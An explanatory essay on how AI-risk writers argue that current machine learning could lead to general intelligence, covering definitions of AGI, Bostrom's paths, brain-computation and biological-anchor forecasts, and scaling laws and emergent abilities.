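# How AI risk writers explain the route from today's machine learning to artificial general intelligence

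## What general intelligence means and what a route to it must explain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A decade ago, the idea was considered far-fetched. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that many of the largest AI organisations now hope to build AGI within the next ten years. Some people who study this work, and some who do it, warn that it could end in catastrophe because people might lose control of the systems or use them to do enormous harm.

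A warning of that kind needs an account of how the system comes to exist. Writers on AI risk have proposed several routes, or sequences of technical steps from present methods to AGI: larger models, training by trial and error, software agents, AI that does AI research, new learning methods, copies of human brains in software, and devices that connect brains to computers. Critics say that nobody has properly explained any of these routes, and a few say that no route through learning can exist.

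### Defining the destination

"General" is the difficult word in the phrase. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks, and nobody takes a chess computer for a general intellect. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had given of human intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

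Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that takes actions, and μ is an environment, which responds with observations and a numerical reward. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, with a cap on the total reward in each. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simpler environments count for more.

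Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, could not make this adjustment because it could only play chess. It therefore scores lower on their formula than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

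Nobody can compute the universal intelligence score, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuited to testing real agents directly. The definition is useful because it specifies what "general" means and makes intelligence a matter of degree, with no natural dividing line at the human level.

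Anyone who wants to set a threshold for general intelligence has to do so by comparing systems with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets five such thresholds, based on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
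| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system can hold any of these ranks either narrowly, meaning in one domain, or generally. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this treats generality as something a system either has or lacks, and proposed five grades of breadth instead.

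Because papers use "AGI" for different levels of ability, a forecast that AGI will arrive by some date can be true in one paper's sense and false in another's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, prepare for Exceptional AGI, meaning a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues, mostly at the same company, use "AGI" for the Competent level, which is roughly that of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The two papers share three authors.

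Superintelligence is a stage beyond general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

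### How present systems learn

Most current attempts to reach AGI are based on artificial neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces these networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to describe the nervous system, treated each brain cell as a switch that is either on or off. They argued that a network of such switches could carry out simple calculations.

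A modern neural network is a very long calculation. Numbers that stand for words or pixels pass through many layers of simple units and come out as a prediction. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's parameters. Large models can have a trillion of them, and nobody sets them by hand. They start with random values, so the network's first predictions are useless. Training software measures the error, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce it, and shifts them all slightly in the helpful direction. It repeats this a great many times. The procedure is called gradient descent, and *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* compares it to a hiker who gets from a mountaintop to a valley by making sure that every step goes downhill. The hiker can do this without a map, and engineers can likewise train a network to do something they would have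 no idea how to program.

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next piece of text at each point in a very large collection, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Developers then tune the model, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have recently begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. After training, the parameters no longer change, even as the model works, whereas a new employee learns the job over the first few months.

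Developers also turn models into agents. An agent in this sense, which is narrower than Legg and Hutter's, is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, some form of memory, and feedback from its surroundings.

### Bostrom's five routes

Language models of this kind did not yet exist when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book's second chapter lists five ways a superintelligence might arrive. The first is artificial intelligence, whose core is expected to be learning, handling uncertainty, and forming concepts, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the chapter. Whole brain emulation would scan a human brain in great detail and run a model of it on a computer. Improving biological cognition would make people themselves cleverer, for instance through genetic engineering. Brain-computer interfaces would pass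 signals directly between a brain and a machine. Better networks and organisations would link many minds in ways that make the whole group more capable.

*A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* sets out how Bostrom ranked the five paths. Artificial intelligence and emulation could each lead to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form of it, and smarter people would also speed up work on the other paths. Networks and organisations matter mainly because they could help develop AI and emulation. Brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

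Of the two leading paths, AI and brain emulation, Bostrom leaned towards AI, but in a 2014 article for The Conversation he wrote that nobody knew which path would succeed first. He expected work on emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, before even a crude emulation ran. Researchers were split. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46% of respondents who attended conferences on AGI chose emulation, compared with 0% of those among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

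Bostrom took the number of routes on the list as a reason to think that somebody would eventually succeed, since any one route is enough and another could still work if one failed. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of five routes had an independent 20% chance of success, the probability of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

But that figure is high mostly because it assumes the routes are independent. AI and emulation both need cheap computing, so a long stall in chip-making would set back both. If all five routes succeeded or failed together, the figure would drop back to 20%. A weak route also adds little to the total, and Bostrom himself considers at least one of the five weak.

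### The turn to prosaic AGI

Bostrom's article also divides the AI route into neuromorphic AI, a mathematical approach that works from first principles, and brute-force methods such as simulated evolution. A large network that learns from text does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It draws a little on biology and a lot on brute force. People can also build it without understanding it very well, which is the feature Bostrom disliked in both neuromorphic AI and brute-force methods.

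In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that is built with known methods and reveals nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, but did not present it as a confident forecast. He thought that recent decades favoured it, because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require someone to understand how to think.

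Christiano focused on prosaic AI mainly because researchers could already study it. A researcher in 2016 could write down a learning system that might, with enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, become superhuman, and could ask what would go wrong with it. Nobody could do the same for an invention that did not exist yet. Christiano added that powerful AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and that preparation mattered most in that case. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) similarly set out a research agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how to keep learning systems in line with their operators' interests as they grow more capable.

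This changed what an account of the route had to cover. Bostrom's readers could ask which of five technologies would mature first, but on the prosaic view most of the technology already exists, and the open question is what it will do with more resources and some modifications.

By 2025 the prosaic view had become a planning assumption. Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. By this they mean that developers will keep using learning and search to turn growing amounts of computation and data into ability, while improving the algorithms and building tools and agents around the models. They say the assumption could be wrong if progress stalls before the systems become dangerous, or if a different paradigm takes over.

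Genewein and colleagues, however, report fairly broad agreement that pretraining and tuning in their present form will not reach human-level AGI. They say researchers are looking hard for the missing ingredients, including much longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training. They class such additions as an evolution of the paradigm. A sceptic could fairly call some of them new inventions, in which case an AGI that depended on them would hardly be prosaic. The term is loose enough that it helps to check how broadly a given writer uses it.

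### Three kinds of answer

"How would we get there?" can draw three quite different replies, and it is easy to take one for another.

The least demanding claim is that AGI is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence, so physical systems can have it. Bostrom concluded from this only that AGI is possible, and left open how much effort it would take to produce such intelligence on purpose. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, shows how far an argument for possibility can be from a way to build a working machine. AIXI achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. Bostrom's article cites it as a case where we already know code that would produce a superintelligence, given a physically impossible amount of computing power.

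An extrapolation extends the growth curve of some quantity until it crosses a threshold. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) extrapolates computer speed to estimates of the brain's processing power. He multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second. Hans Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was 10^14. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024.

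So an extrapolation can supply dates, which a possibility argument cannot. These dates were for hardware, though, and Bostrom pointed out that superintelligence also needs software. He therefore had to argue separately that neuroscience would soon reveal enough about how brains learn for programmers to imitate them. He also doubted that the trend in processor speed could support predictions more than about fifteen years ahead.

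A writer who gives a causal mechanism identifies the process that would produce the missing abilities and explains why it should work. Bostrom does this in his description of brain emulation. Technicians slice a preserved brain and photograph the slices, software traces the connections, modellers add what is known about each type of neuron, and a large computer runs the result. Any of these steps might fail, but a critic can identify the one they expect to fail.

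For prosaic AGI the mechanism is harder to state. Gradient descent only lowers an error score or raises a reward. Writers have to explain why a network trained this way should become competent at tasks unlike those in its training, since without that breadth it would be a narrow system like Deep Blue. They also have to explain where the abilities that models still lack will come from.

Few routes have all three kinds of support. Genewein and colleagues consider four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. In recursive improvement, AI speeds up AI research, which is the loop behind I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". They note that forecasters can fit a model to past data only for scale. For the other three pathways, forecasters have to rely much more on the mechanism.

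### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Genewein and colleagues judge current AI models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, even by their median-human standard. Among the feats they list, AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and have produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. The systems have also translated the 500,000 lines of a software project called Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Working autonomously, they have found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let a user gain unauthorised privileges, and drafted the patches. But the models still have trouble learning continually, coping with very long contexts, and making robust plans.

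## Arguing from brains and evolution that AGI can be built

Some writers take the evolution of human intelligence as a sign that AGI is possible in principle and feasible for engineers to build. They reason that natural selection worked blindly, whereas engineers can plan ahead, so engineers with enough computation and some insight should be able to do the same. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

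Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that start from the fact that evolution produced intelligence. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence about how hard it is to find a design for intelligence. If blind search found one, such designs cannot be extremely rare, and skilled engineers will probably find one too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last step depends on optimism about engineers, which needs separate evidence. Someone optimistic enough would not need the evolutionary premise, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat blind search.

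The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast computer by generating many artificial brains, testing them, and breeding variations of the best. To estimate the computing power needed, Shulman and Bostrom start with the world's 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

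The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. At the pace of improvement Shulman and Bostrom assumed, a century of progress would only just approach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of the selection was for other things, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or 25, so they doubted that the literal version of the argument works.

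### Observer selection

Both arguments also assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth is much weaker evidence for this than it seems, because planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody on them to notice. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone living on such a planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it arose almost everywhere.

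Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Under self-sampling alone, one of these people, knowing nothing else, should consider heads and tails equally likely, but with self-indication added, they should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

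Self-indication therefore supports the evolutionary argument strongly enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence, because far more planets produce observers like us if intelligence evolves easily. The same rule would also make people certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave that idea any chance above zero. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will find such conclusions hard to accept.

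Under self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. The selection effect guarantees only that every step on the way to humans happened once, so the useful evidence is of steps that happened more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever on separate branches too. So the path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable animal brain was probably not a freak event, although the octopus's design might never have been able to evolve into human-level intelligence.

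The timing of evolution gives mixed evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we have no reason to expect the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to match the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's history. We appeared late, so intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, which would mean that most planets with life never produce it.

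However, the same model limits how many very unlikely steps there can have been. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period. If evolution has to complete n hard steps in order, the chance that it finishes by time t is proportional to t^n. With many hard steps, nearly all of the few successful planets would finish near the end of their habitable periods. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's, with 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion years left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would finish this early. With a hundred, the share would be about one in five billion.

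It also matters which steps were hard. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, intelligent aliens would be rare, but building AI would be no harder, because engineers do not have to repeat those steps. Under the model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The evidence against a hard step is weaker for the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, and for the final development of human-level intelligence, which no other surviving species has reached. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it.

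### How much a brain computes

The brain can also guide estimates of how much computing power would be enough for AGI. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to forecast AI. He tried four methods of estimating the computing power in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

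Carlsmith put the most trust in the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought the brain's other processes, including learning, would probably fit within that range. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 assumed a similar number of synapses but 100 signals a second at each one, which accounts for most of the difference between his figure and the middle of Carlsmith's range.

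The functional method estimates the whole brain's computing power by taking a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do and scaling up the computation they use. Estimates based on Moravec's work on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second, while those based on neural networks that predict the retina's signals range from 10^16 to 10^20. Estimates based on image-recognition networks and the visual cortex range from 10^13 to about 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith called two of the numbers behind them "very made-up".

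The limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. Matching a brain could take more than this, because the brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits. Carlsmith looked only briefly at the communication method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information.

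Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do everything a brain can do, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He was estimating how much computation would be enough, and he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the fewest a better design could use.

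By this estimate, the hardware to run a human-level system already existed in 2020. A single $10,000 graphics chip could perform up to 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could perform about 4 × 10^17. The software did not yet exist. Machine learning developers create software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it once.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford it. TAI here means a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. The estimates rest on six "anchors", or guesses based on biology.

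The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach full productivity, and the brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because neural networks learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. The multiplication gave 10^27. Cotra then ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built transformative AI by then if so little were enough. This raised the estimate to 10^28.

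The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives an upper bound, based on energy use, of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which is close for estimates of this kind.

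The evolution anchor is 10^17 times the unadjusted lifetime figure because it includes the blind search that produced a brain very good at learning. The lifetime figure covers only what a child learns after starting with such a brain. How much computation engineers would need depends on how much of evolution's search they can skip.

Most of Cotra's weight went on three neural network anchors, which combine a brain-sized model with what was known about training neural networks. Cotra allowed the model ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. Existing networks suggested that a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and a scaling law, which is a fitted formula relating quantities such as model size and data, gave the number of training examples. The total is then:

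training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It might be about a second for predicting a word, but could be years for skills whose results take a long time to appear. The genome anchor uses the same formula with long examples and only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact system.

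| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short | Examples of about half a minute | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long | Examples of about a year | 10^38 | 20% |
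| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

### From computation to dates

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra then estimated how much computation a project could afford in each future year and how likely that was to be enough. The model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

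Cotra chose 2050 as the median. More aggressive assumptions moved it to 2040 and more conservative ones to 2090, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, describes the estimates as "very much in flux".

Progress was faster than Cotra forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the forecast with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, whose efficiency doubled every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Efficiency at the frontier tripled every year.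 When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the forecast moved to 2030.

Training runs can also be placed roughly on Cotra's scale. Google's 2022 language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the unadjusted lifetime figure. Epoch AI's data show the raw computation available for training growing 3.6-fold a year. If the largest runs grew at that rate after PaLM, they would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. That is about 400 times the computation of a human childhood, and the evolution anchor is more than 10^14 times larger still. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation, but even a large error would leave it between the two.

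Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison should account for later improvements. Threefold gains each year for six years multiply the figure by about 730, to 3 × 10^29. That is above the adjusted lifetime anchor and about a thirtieth of the lowest neural network anchor.

### Yudkowsky's objection

As Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all, because a machine designed differently from a brain could need far more or far less computation. Yudkowsky also expected progress to come from unpredictable new paradigms rather than steady gains in efficiency, and thought that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast.

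Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "Lifetime Anchor"*, gives examples of how much a program's design can affect the amount of computation it needs. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, or very slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Some circuits of neurons only send a wave of activity round and round. Simulating one might mean modelling 30 neurons and all their connections, but a programmer who understood what the circuit was for could replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

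One reply is that Cotra's forecast was not meant to cover every way of building AI. Epoch AI's summary describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives, and a better design would bring it sooner. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of ignoring better designs, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that the forecast errs towards being too late. It gives less reason to think the anchors are high enough. PaLM used more computation than a growing child's brain and was nowhere near as capable as an adult, so matching the brain's computation with a worse design is clearly not sufficient.

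The other reply is based on the forecast's record. Alexander argues that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has happened, and that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. But Alexander also says Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner, whether through existing methods or new ones.

The record supports Yudkowsky on another point. Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic efficiency, or how much computation a given design needs. That amount fell about threefold every year while the brain stayed the same. Cotra was right that the change would be smooth enough to measure, but researchers could learn its speed only from machine learning, not from biology.

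Biology also gives little guidance on what to build. Byrnes considers the possibility that human learning depends on an algorithm very different from those in today's neural networks. In that case, training a transformative model might plausibly cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm, but no amount of money would be enough before then. Cotra's neural network anchors avoid this problem by assuming that existing learning methods will work at a large enough scale. They take the model's approximate size from the brain, but the argument that training such a model would produce general intelligence has to come from machine learning.

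## How learning to predict text could yield general ability

The best-known argument from machine learning is the scaling hypothesis, which the essayist Gwern Branwen set out in 2020, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-3. According to the strong form, once researchers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train larger and larger versions on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear, because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data at once. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker view, in which AGI would need a great deal of computation but engineers would also have to find the right algorithms, more or less copying the brain module by module.

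Gwern's case rests on what a network has to learn to make fewer mistakes. A network that predicts text one character at a time has an error of 8 bits per character if it guesses at random. It soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes about every five characters, which lowers the error to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Next it learns which words tend to appear together, so that a mention of Jefferson makes "Washington" more likely. By about 2 bits, it has started to use the meaning of "after" in "Jefferson was President after", and its sentences begin to make sense.

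From there each gain is smaller and harder to get. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 bits better than the models of the time, and thought that closing this small gap would require nearly everything the models lacked. A network that predicts ice cream will melt in a freezer loses a fraction of a bit on the rare page that mentions the subject. So does one that treats a story's dead characters as alive, or can't track a dozen dinner guests plotting against each other. To eliminate these errors, a network would need facts, some everyday physics, the ability to reason, and a model of what people want and believe.

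Predicting text can take more skill than writing it, so a network's ability isn't limited to that of the people who wrote the text. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each the product of two primes, and gives the two primes after each number. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply the primes, but a network that predicts them from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. No network will do this for very large primes, but the example shows that perfect prediction would take more than human intelligence.

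This argument describes a perfect or nearly perfect predictor. It leaves open whether gradient descent would ever find the abilities in question, and how well a network could predict text using simpler tricks. Gwern was optimistic because errors had kept falling smoothly as networks grew, and because GPT-3 could do some arithmetic and translation after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

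### The scaling law

Researchers usually measure prediction error as a loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over a large number of tokens. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.

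In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because earlier text doesn't always determine what comes next, such as whether the writer likes chocolate or coffee. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the corresponding term for limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

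Their own flagship model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the loss becomes

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much as the first, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^23. The increase halves the part of the loss above the floor and lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. A further hundredfold increase would reduce the loss by only another 0.06. A sceptic can call these steeply diminishing returns, and is plainly right about the loss. Gwern would reply that the last small reductions are the ones that require thought.

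These coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed part of the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original coefficients matched the data poorly and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. Their estimates were E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the loss in the example falls from about 1.97 to 1.89. The new floor, E, is slightly higher than the loss that the old coefficients predict for the larger model. The formula therefore shows that loss falls smoothly with scale much better than it shows where the fall will end.

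The coefficients also apply only to a particular way of training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipes with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, in small runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. At that size, reaching the same performance on a set of fairly easy benchmarks took a twelfth of the computation with the newer text, and the newer recipes reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. A developer who changes the data or the design therefore gets a different curve, and the formula doesn't predict how much such changes can help.

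### From prediction error to ability

Nobody can tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which language models had scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. They called such abilities "emergent", because nobody could have predicted them by extending the results of smaller models. On three-digit addition, for example, the small models in the GPT-3 family were almost always wrong, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was right about 80% of the time. If abilities do arrive like this, a somewhat larger model could have a dangerous skill that its developer had no warning of.

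Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
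|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but on a chart the right-hand column looks like a skill appearing suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two harsh scoring rules. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh metric.

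Scoring explains much of the mystery, but this offers limited reassurance because many real tasks have unforgiving metrics. A program with one wrong line may not run at all. Anyone who wants to predict when a model will write working programs still has to forecast the scores in the right-hand column, which requires knowing how many steps have to go right. Scoring also doesn't account for every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted benchmark results against loss and found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their loss passed a threshold, even under smoother metrics. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

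Attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. In one test on eight benchmarks, researchers used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the rest, partly because scores on those benchmarks fluctuate during training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted a single law to about 100 public models instead of training their own. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into ability. After the researchers accounted for this, several abilities that others had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, which the researchers could predict from weaker models.

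So prediction error tells us something about ability, at least for tasks that resemble the benchmarks. But for the tasks that matter most to an argument about AGI, such as original research in neuroscience, nobody knows how low the error would need to be, or has a good way to find out beforehand.

### Prediction and understanding

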